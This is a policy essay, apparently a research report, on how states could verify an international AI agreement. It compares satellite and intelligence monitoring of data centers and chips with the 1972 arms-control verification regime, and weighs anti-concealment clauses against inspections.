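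A list of detected violations cannot include the undetected ones. If the Soviet Union had committed ten violations and the United States had found eight, the American record would show eight successes and no failures. Perry made a similar point when he wrote that failures of verification "become evident only retrospectively". Krasnoyarsk is a rare case in which the failure did become evident. In early 1983 an American official could have told Congress in good faith that there was no sign of a forbidden radar there, but that would already have been wrong for about two years.

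This objection is correct, but it matters less for silos than for radars. Hiding one silo would have gained the Soviet Union almost nothing, and to hide a hundred it would have had to escape notice a hundred times. Graybeal added that cheating has drawbacks even when nobody notices. A secret program may take longer and cost more, and a weapon that cannot be tested properly may not work. He thought "adequate" verification was a matter of judgment, since someone who believes a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack can tolerate more uncertainty than someone who worries about the exact balance.

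The claim that unilateral monitoring was adequate is much weaker for some of the ABM Treaty's other rules. A single radar could matter a great deal, and some of what the treaty banned was hard to recognize even in plain view. In its December 1987 report, the Reagan administration said it had too little evidence to assess whether Soviet air-defense missiles had gained a forbidden ability to intercept strategic missiles. It called the evidence on mobile missile defenses ambiguous. The administration was quick to accuse Moscow of cheating, so its uncertainty is good evidence that US monitoring could not settle these questions.

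Inspections reduced the number of places to hide a violation but did not eliminate them. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that its army had SS-23s, a type of missile that the INF Treaty had required the Soviet Union to destroy. The United States had not known about them, and its inspectors had no right to visit the sites where they were kept.

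## Monitoring AI development from outside

An AI agreement without inspectors would need something that satellites could count, as they counted silos under the 1972 agreements. The obvious candidate is the data center, a building full of computers. A training run, the process that produces an AI model, uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the largest data centers can draw as much power as a city the size of San Diego. Researchers measure a training run's compute by its total number of operations and a data center's speed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

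*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to monitor AI development without the other state's consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It calls all five national technical means, a broader use of the term than in 1972, when it covered satellites and other equipment but not human sources.

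### Finding the buildings

The best public evidence on finding data centers comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). A year later it covered 96, which together could supply their computers with 15.1 gigawatts (Epoch AI, *Data centers*).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the search for AI data centers usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a rumor. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite pictures of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: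 large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the total, which Epoch estimates from chip sales. An intelligence agency's chance of finding a given data center could be higher than 46 percent, because an agency has better satellites and more analysts, and Epoch did not try to cover everything. But it could also be lower, since many owners announced their sites and local authorities published the permits, and a rival government might not get that help.

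A site in China is a closer test of what one state could learn about another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia. Crews began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch's researchers inferred this from colored smears over some of the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were moving. Later pictures showed water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside a second building. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

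Horinger also shows how little the early pictures reveal. Crews cleared all three zones at the same time, but only two later received the cooling equipment of an AI data center. The site was not secret. Work began with an official ceremony, and Epoch used company disclosures and a local government announcement as well as its pictures.

### Estimating power and chips

Epoch's researchers estimate a data center's power by counting its cooling units and calculating each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans. They multiply the number of units by that capacity, then subtract an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

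Epoch expects its estimates of a data center's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, but misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

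An uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 would make it hard to establish a violation near a treaty limit. Suppose an agreement capped each data center at 100 megawatts and analysts estimated one at 120. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 86 to 168 megawatts, so the site might be legal. A government would have to wait for a larger excess before accusing anyone, or ask the owner for an explanation.

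To estimate compute from power, analysts also need to know which chips a data center uses. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2, the large SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Horinger needs about 2.1 because its Huawei chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from records and estimates of who bought which chips, which would not work well if the buyer hid its purchases.

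FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the satellite images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies. Governments would therefore need to agree on a method before discussing a disputed estimate, or they would end up arguing about how to model the cooling rather than about the building.

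### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, so infrared sensors can help show whether a building is operating. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites because the heat is difficult to mask, though they also suggest that pumping it into a large body of water could mask it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, presents measurements of physical signatures as a way to confirm suspicions about a known site, not to search for unknown ones. Seismic sensors might detect activity at an underground data center hidden from cameras, although the owner could try to dampen the vibrations.

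Electricity use would better indicate how much computing a site could do. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could steal data from the grid operator or measure grid activity with its own devices. They expect such measurements to reveal only large violations. *How to Catch a GPU* expresses more doubt, because power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation and a rival state could tell its utilities to refuse.

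There would also be many false leads. The survey cites an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. A builder could avoid the grid by putting the data center inside a power plant.

### Chip sales and customs records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than trying to detect secret data centers. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so monitoring those companies is easier than searching a country. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. If engineers learn to spread a training run over many sites, a state could use several small data centers as one large one, and none would look important from above.

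The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose "Plan A" proposes that the United States and China jointly slow AI development. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 225,000, nearly three times Horinger's capacity.

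The estimate also depends on customer records, which not everyone can get. Epoch had to build its sales figures from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often do not publish exact numbers. Washington could probably compel Nvidia to hand over its customer list, but Beijing could not. In 1972 both governments had satellites that could photograph the other's silos, so their means of checking were roughly equal. Sales records would give the United States a considerable advantage, so China might not accept an agreement that depended on them.

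Customs records can reveal a surge in chip imports beyond what a country's known data centers need. They reveal less about chips made domestically. China's output is still small, partly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Import records are therefore quite informative now but will become less so.

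### Intelligence on companies

People inside a company know things that no sensor outside it can detect, such as the purpose of a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists national intelligence among six approaches that could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. Intelligence gathering has precedents, and a state may be able to do it alone. But the paper calls its effectiveness unclear, and other governments would have trouble checking the findings. The paper also calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear. It would depend on how many people knew of the violation and how loyal they were.

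Intelligence agencies could also intercept network traffic and look for patterns typical of a large training run. An agreement's wording would determine whether this was lawful monitoring. It would have the same weakness as American telemetry intercepts, because a government that complained about what it had found would reveal how it had intercepted the information.

### A data center built over 18 months

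Satellites have the best chance of finding a forbidden data center while it is under construction. The sites in Epoch's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Suppose one takes 18 months, a satellite photographs it every month, and analysts have a 20 percent chance of recognizing it in each picture. By the formula used for silos, the chance of missing it in all 18 pictures is 0.8^18, or about 1.8 percent. If analysts have a 50 percent chance with each picture, the chance of missing it in all 18 is about one in 260,000.

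These results assume every picture is equally useful, which Horinger shows is wrong. If analysts can recognize a data center only in the last six months, when the cooling units arrive, and each picture has a 20 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of missing it is 0.8^6, or 26 percent. They also lose at least a year of warning. Good disguise, such as a roof over a silo, could hide a site in every picture.

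*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme form of concealment, a seabed data center with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Satellite images combined with supplier monitoring would probably be good at detecting its construction. Finding it afterward would be much harder, though maintenance work might still reveal it. Such a site would make sense only for a government that cared more about secrecy than about cost or performance. A mine is a more plausible hiding place because technicians could reach the chips easily and the digging would look like ordinary mining.

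The history of nuclear inspections is another reason not to rely on known sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Later systems, which combined inspections with information from other sources, including national intelligence agencies, had no known major failures.

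### A training run in a declared building

Under the formula, repeated looks do little to catch a forbidden training run in a known, legal data center, because *p*, the chance that one look reveals the violation, is close to zero. The fans turn and the building gives off heat whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If *p* is exactly zero, no number of looks will reveal the run. Even if each weekly look had a 2 percent chance of revealing it, a 12-week run would escape detection 78 percent of the time.

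A data center's power use might vary in a distinctive way during training. But an analyst learns nothing from a pattern that appears just as often during permitted work, and a state that wanted to cheat could try to make the patterns match. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a data center's work from its power consumption if a well-resourced government was trying to mislead the monitor. They think temporary access to the code might make it feasible, but that would require the other side's cooperation.

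A training run in an existing building also needs no construction, so there is no 18-month warning. Week-old pictures were good enough for silos, but they would be much less useful for a training run that might already be over.

### Which rules leave a trace

How well a state could check an AI agreement from outside therefore depends mostly on what the agreement limits.

| Possible rule | What outsiders could detect | What would stay hidden |
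|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of data centers | Construction, cooling units and substations | Small or well-disguised sites, and the exact number of chips |
| Cap on the compute in a training run | The most that a site of that size could do | How the owner divides the chips among different jobs |
| Ban on a kind of training | Almost nothing | Which method the chips are running |
| Limit on what models can do | The abilities of released models | Models that a company keeps to itself |

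A cap on data centers most closely resembles the 1972 limits on launchers. Its main weakness is that many small sites can add up to a large one. Epoch acknowledges that it may miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of as few as 5,000 chips might take part in a distributed run. A low cap would address this, but the monitor would then have to search for thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

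A cap on training compute is much harder to check, because a big data center can look the same whether it stays under the cap or exceeds it. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and chips run at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed. If one run could use every chip at a site, it would reach the cap in about 32 hours at Colossus 2 and 18 days at Horinger. An outside estimate can rule out a violation only if the site is too small to reach the cap, and about 4,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in a year. They would need only three to eight megawatts, depending on the chips.

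A country's total computing capacity is also a poor guide to how much of it goes into training frontier models. The five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips to serve cloud customers and recommend content.

A ban on one kind of training would leave even less to observe. Reinforcement learning, for instance, improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, usually after it has learned to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly identical scores for predicting text but rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which a developer can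 do in the same building as the earlier training.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to separate research that makes models more capable from other work. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the user, the model and the data. They argue that the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, and that additional auditing, which would also rely on evidence from inside the company, could limit the error to about 6 percent.

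A foreign government can check whether a released model stays within a capability limit by testing it as any customer could, but it cannot test a model that the developer has not released. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development would give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes.

Published studies mostly agree that outside monitoring is not enough on its own. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six approaches. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives an optimistic forecast that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years, but one of its main schemes requires them to install special hardware inside the buildings.

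### Less compute for the same capability

A rule about buildings or compute would be useful only as long as dangerous models needed a lot of both. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

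On the same assumptions, about 16,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would need 14 to 34 megawatts, well under the size below which Epoch starts to miss data centers. The overestimates are a problem for treaty drafters as well as monitors. A government that set a cap at 10^26 operations because it believed frontier models needed more would have left most of the year's Claude models unrestricted.

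The training compute needed for a given capability is also falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that it falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Over the 18 months it takes to build a data center, a fourfold annual decline would compound to eightfold, and a tenfold annual decline to about 32-fold. A fixed cap on compute would therefore allow better models every year without anyone breaking it, much as a fixed number of silos allowed more warheads once each missile could carry several.

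In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A assumes that governments can safely publish better training methods because they will be monitoring all the data centers large enough to use them. That assumption fails if small data centers are enough. Another user replied that a secret project would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

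Vladimir Nesov objected in the same discussion that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covered only most of the released models, and Nesov guessed that the strongest had used more than 10^26 operations. He estimated that matching one of them with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 operations. This is a fair objection to the claim that monitoring compute is already useless, but it would make the buildings little easier to find, since the 16,000 chips in the example could do a run of that size.

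A cap on large data centers would probably still slow a country's AI development, because companies use compute for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run. Kaplan himself described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But even if the cap slowed development, a monitor might not be able to tell from the buildings how capable the models inside had become.

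OpenAI's recent progress shows how much AI development can change without any outward sign. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a measure of how badly the company's models predict text, which has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders learned this because OpenAI chose to publish the numbers. Even then, they could not easily tell how capability had changed, because other indicators did not accelerate as much and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital.

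### Who is using the building

In 1972, a missile silo in Kazakhstan and the missile in it both belonged to the Soviet Union. Analysts can infer much less about who controls the computing in a data center from its location, because a customer can use its chips from another country. One of the five largest sites by power in Epoch's database is in Johor, Malaysia. Analysts can estimate its size from pictures, but Epoch acknowledges that a data center's users, and their shares of it, are often secret even when Epoch has identified everything else.

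Chinese AI companies have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Nobody outside the industry seems to know how much compute they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that researchers had a reasonable idea of how many chips China made and bought, but not of how much compute it used through cloud providers, which did not publish the figure. An agreement limiting compute in Chinese territory would not cover this use, while one limiting the compute used by Chinese companies would require customer records from several other countries.

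ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute unless providers have to identify their customers. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Washington may learn more from licensing than it could from satellites about who uses a given data center. But a company could hide its use by renting through a shell company, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to evade financial monitoring.

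## A non-interference and anti-concealment clause for an AI agreement

Outside monitoring can find large data centers but reveals little about what their chips are doing. Even so, some proposals for AI treaties borrow the monitoring clauses of 1972, in one case almost word for word. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think such AI could cause human extinction. They do not expect governments to sign the treaty soon.

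Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the earlier examples, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. Each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility it has declared to the coalition.

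### The 1972 wording in a 2025 draft

Article X of the draft requires each party to use the national technical means (NTM) "at its disposal" in line with international law. It forbids interference with other parties' NTM and deliberate concealment that impedes them. The draft cites the ABM Treaty as the source of this language but changes it in important ways.

The 1972 agreements did not define national technical means. The draft defines them as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and imaging capabilities, along with other remote sensing. The word "cyber" could extend the treaty's protection to hacking.

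The draft also leaves out the exception for current practices. This closes the loophole that the Heritage Foundation complained about in the 1970s, but a company that has always done its computing behind thick walls would have to argue that its concealment was not "deliberate."

Another problem is that the concealment clause binds only governments. The draft's ban on large training runs requires each government to stop companies from carrying them out too, but the concealment clause only prohibits a party from using concealment itself. If a company hid a data center, its government could truthfully say that the government had hidden nothing.

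Article V mostly solves this problem by making governments responsible for declaring all clusters above the limit, including private ones. It also bars them from splitting up, hiding or reassigning chips to avoid this duty. An undeclared cluster would therefore be a violation whether or not anyone meant to hide it, and a failure to declare is much easier to prove than deliberate concealment. The 1972 agreements had no equivalent rule because neither side had to declare its silos.

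The draft does not rely on satellites for most of its verification. Scher and colleagues write that NTM would not detect every dangerous violation, so they add inspections:

- Declared sites would accept continuous checks by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors and functions built into the chips. Where these were inadequate, the owner would have to switch the chips off.
- American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations.
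- A country would have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year.

Consensus voting in the Executive Council weakens the rule on suspected sites, because the council's first members, the United States and China, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. In 1970 the Soviet Union would discuss only inspections that the host could refuse, and the draft gives the two most important hosts much the same right. The drafters modeled the rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) points out that the convention gives the host no right of refusal, and that no state has yet used the treaty to demand an inspection.

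The draft also requires an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The question about the Soviet launch-control silos took almost four years to settle. A deadline would speed up the first answer, but in that case the Soviet answer was true and the United States still needed years to believe it.

### Watching without a treaty

Other studies give NTM clauses much less space. Wasil and colleagues note that states can use remote sensing without any agreement, but that commitments like those in START could prevent interference and make it easier to exchange data. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for controlling AI computing. Six would use satellites to look for hidden capacity, while only two list cyber or signals intelligence.

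*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that unilateral monitoring can give a general picture of another state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power. It calls this monitoring "of limited use" for checking compliance with rules about computations, and describes checks that need the other state's cooperation as more promising.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world without such cooperation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states will watch one another's AI projects and sabotage any that might give one state dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States would need to monitor one another well, but they would not have to promise to tolerate being monitored.

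A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centers. A missile silo was a target too, but its concrete gave it some chance of surviving an attack. A data center is easier to damage because it has cooling equipment on its roof and needs a substation nearby. Showing one to a rival is therefore riskier than showing a silo, unless the rival has also promised not to attack or sabotage it.

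The draft treaty only partly avoids this difficulty. Article XII allows parties to respond to illegal AI development with cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The drafters see an advantage in keeping chips in a few declared places, where they are easier to disable. A government that planned to comply might accept this, but one that feared a false accusation would not like it. A defender of either plan could reply that the largest data centers are too big to hide anyway, which is true for now but does not apply to smaller ones.

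### Hacking as a means of verification

Under the 1972 wording, the treaty would protect only monitoring that is consistent with international law. Satellites, including those that measure heat, clearly meet this condition, but lawyers and governments disagree about whether hacking does.

On one view, hacking to gather information is lawful because international law has never banned espionage and most powerful states practice it. In 2018 the British attorney general said he was not persuaded that there was a specific rule against cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On this view, copying the job records of a foreign data center resembles listening to a missile test from a ship.

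The opposing view is that a hacker who enters a server in another country violates that country's sovereignty, as the U-2 did when it entered Soviet airspace. France said in 2019 that another state may breach French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without authorization. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not illegal in itself but that the way a state carries it out may be.

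The negotiators of 1972 left a similar question open and it did little harm, at least for satellites, but leaving it open for hacking would cause trouble almost every day. Suppose Chinese intelligence reads an American data center's records through a flaw in its software. If this is a protected means of verification, fixing the flaw is interference. Companies constantly fix flaws without knowing who is exploiting them, and they could hardly stop. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this conflict, warning that better security for AI systems might make it harder to use cyber intelligence for verification.

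A satellite can only observe a missile silo, but a hacker who can read a data center's records may also be able to copy the model or damage it. The draft makes this worse by listing cyber capabilities as a means of verification in one article and cyber sabotage as a means of enforcement in another, so an operator who found an intruder could not tell whether the purpose was verification or sabotage.

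A treaty could try to protect hacking only when its purpose is verification. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a similar distinction by purpose in 2015, when they agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict other spying. American officials later accused China of breaking it. Purpose would be at least as hard to establish for AI, because the file that proves a violation might also contain a valuable training method.

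It would be simpler to treat hackers as the 1972 agreements treated human spies, whom they neither banned nor protected. Each government could go on hacking the other and expelling the other's hackers. The treaty would not protect hacking, one of the few unilateral means that might reveal a training run, but it is hard to see how it could.

### Hiding a data center or just not showing it

Whether concealing a data center would violate the anti-concealment duty depends mainly on whether the concealment is deliberate and whether it impedes NTM, as it did for a roof over a silo. The table covers a hypothetical agreement that limits large data centers and copies the 1972 wording without the exception for current practices.

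| Act | Possible innocent reason | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Building underground and disguising the vents | None for the disguise | A violation |
| Building underground openly | Cooling, or protection from attack | Open to dispute |
| Pumping heat into a lake or the sea | Cheap cooling | Allowed, unless the design makes sense only as a disguise |
| Filing false ownership records | Hiding a purchase from competitors | Probably outside the clause |
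| Encrypting data and network traffic | Protecting customers and models | Probably allowed |
| Keeping chip numbers and training methods secret | Protecting trade secrets | Allowed |
| Computing indoors | Computers need shelter | Allowed |

Companies already openly build data centers underground, so an underground site is not proof of bad intent. Tencent has one in tunnels in southwestern China, and a Norwegian company runs one in a former mine. Analysts would have to look for features that serve only to hide the site, such as vents disguised as farm buildings.

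They could treat heat the same way. Google cools a data center in Finland with seawater, which is sensible on that coast. If a builder laid a long, expensive pipe to a lake where cooling towers would have worked, it would have more to explain. Baker and colleagues point out that unusual hiding places also create witnesses, since few companies know how to build a data center underwater and their employees might talk.

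False ownership records could hide who controls a data center better than a roof could. The 1972 clause would not cover them, because it forbids concealment from national technical means (NTM), such as satellites, which cannot detect false records. It would cover them under the definition used by Wasil and colleagues, which counts financial intelligence as NTM. A treaty that relied on company records would be safer with a separate rule against falsifying them. That rule would need careful wording, because developers often buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names to keep sellers from raising the price.

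Encryption is the hardest case. SALT II banned encoding telemetry whenever it impeded verification, whatever the reason for the encoding. That made some sense for missile tests, because engineers could run them without encoding the data. Applied to a data center, the same rule would ban the ordinary encryption that protects hospital records from criminals, because it also keeps out foreign intelligence. An AI agreement could restrict covers and camouflage based on their effect, but it would have to restrict encryption based on its purpose or not at all.

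Some acts would be ambiguous even to an observer with full access. A data center's power draw can swing sharply during a training run, and operators smooth out the swings to protect the electricity grid, sometimes by giving idle chips meaningless work. This also removes one of the few outward signs of training.

The drafters could restore the exception for current practices and add the date that the 1972 negotiators failed to include. For buildings, the exception would work better than it did under the 1972 agreements, because commercial satellites have photographed the existing data centers and anyone can consult the pictures. But it would soon be out of date, because the cooling systems of AI data centers have changed with each new generation of chips, whereas silo construction changed slowly. A builder with a new design would have no past practice to cite, even if the design had an innocent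 purpose.

### Which conditions of 1972 still hold

The two governments that made the 1972 agreements owned every weapon the agreements limited. The United States and China have a similar lead in AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of the largest developers. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and companies from one country rent data centers in another. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

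Countries without good satellites would be in a weaker position than either party was in 1972. Baker and colleagues answer that such a country could rely on the United States to catch Chinese violations and on China to catch American ones, since each would want to catch the other. This is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals. This reliance would not help if both preferred to overlook a violation, or if the suspect was an ally of the country with the best satellites.

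The condition of state ownership clearly fails, because private companies own most of the chips and the draft would let them keep ownership. Governments have extended arms control to companies before, as the United States did in 1998 when it passed a law to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its chemical industry. But an anti-concealment clause is difficult to apply to companies because they have many reasons for secrecy. When a Soviet shipyard covered a hull, American analysts could at least assume that the state had approved it, whereas a company may hide a building only to keep information from its competitors.

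Private ownership also makes secrets harder to keep. Companies apply for permits, raise money and recruit in public. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work. Having many contributors is also less helpful in China, where an employee who talked to a foreign government would take a much greater risk.

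Of the things an AI agreement would need to monitor, large data centers are easy enough to see, but training runs are not, and research is harder still. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find all the clusters of that size in the world.

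The condition that holds best for an AI agreement is that both sides depend on satellites. China and the United States each use them to follow the other's forces, and a photograph of a data center reveals less than a photograph of a missile base. By the reasoning that applied to the Soviet Union, neither has much to gain in peacetime from attacking satellites to hide its data centers. Each would therefore give up little by promising not to interfere, and the promise would probably be easy to keep.

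The remaining condition is that both countries already accept the method of monitoring. The United States and China have photographed each other from orbit for decades, and Epoch AI publishes its analysis of a Huawei site as openly as it does for American sites. The two countries have not accepted hacking in the same way. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and China regularly accuses the United States of it.

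The two governments have only just begun to discuss AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The SALT negotiators reached their implied understandings on interference and concealment about a year after their talks began, but by then each side had been photographing the other's missiles for most of a decade.

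### The case for starting without inspectors

None of these treaty proposals relies on NTM alone, but there is a good argument for a first agreement that does. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and Scher and colleagues cite this omission as a precedent for introducing limits in stages. An AI agreement could likewise begin with a cap on the largest data centers, a ban on interference and concealment, and a commission to hear complaints.

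Such an agreement would not let foreigners into data centers, so it would not put models or training methods at risk. This matters because access is likely to be contentious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* warns that rivalry over hardware and military uses leaves the talks vulnerable to worries about access and verification. An agreement without inspectors could also start at once, since the satellites are already in orbit.

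The main objection is that satellites can find only data centers much larger than the ones that matter. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On the assumptions used earlier, a site with 10,000 could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a day and a half and complete 10^26 in about five months.

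The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is 625 times smaller than a site of 10,000, but better training methods are reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The draft uses an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 16 in about six years. If the requirement falls by a factor of ten each year, that would take less than three years.

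A supporter of the limited agreement could reply that the Interim Agreement left out multiple warheads, arguably the more important problem, and was still useful because it gained time. A cap on large data centers could give countries time to develop the verification hardware that *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates would take about five years of serious effort.

How convincing this is depends on how much harm one missed violation could do. A few hidden silos would have mattered little in 1972. If a single secret project could build a superintelligence that nobody can control, as Scher and colleagues fear, then an agreement that misses one project in ten is not good enough. If the aim is instead to slow a race between two large industries, a cap that catches most of the big sites would still help a good deal.

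### The case for inspectors from the start

The argument for inspectors is that they are the only proven way to check what happens inside a building, and that governments could send them now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as currently deployable and finds it has the strongest precedent of any method. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections can often take the place of verification technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none are removed.

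Checks built into the chips are further off. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent both these checks and separate monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. The separate devices would also be needed in large numbers, possibly one for every chip. A treaty that had to wait for this technology might come too late, so in the near term the choice is between inspectors and no access.

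Opponents of inspection can repeat the old Soviet objection that inspectors are spies. The objection is stronger for AI, because a trained model fits on a few storage drives and is therefore much easier to steal than a missile. Inspections are also labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges.

Supporters answer that inspectors would not need to see any code. At Votkinsk, American inspectors checked what left the missile plant without touring the assembly lines. Scher and Thiergart favor a similar rule, under which inspectors would mostly check cables. The owner would divide a data center's chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, which involves sending little data, but they could not efficiently share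 a large training run.

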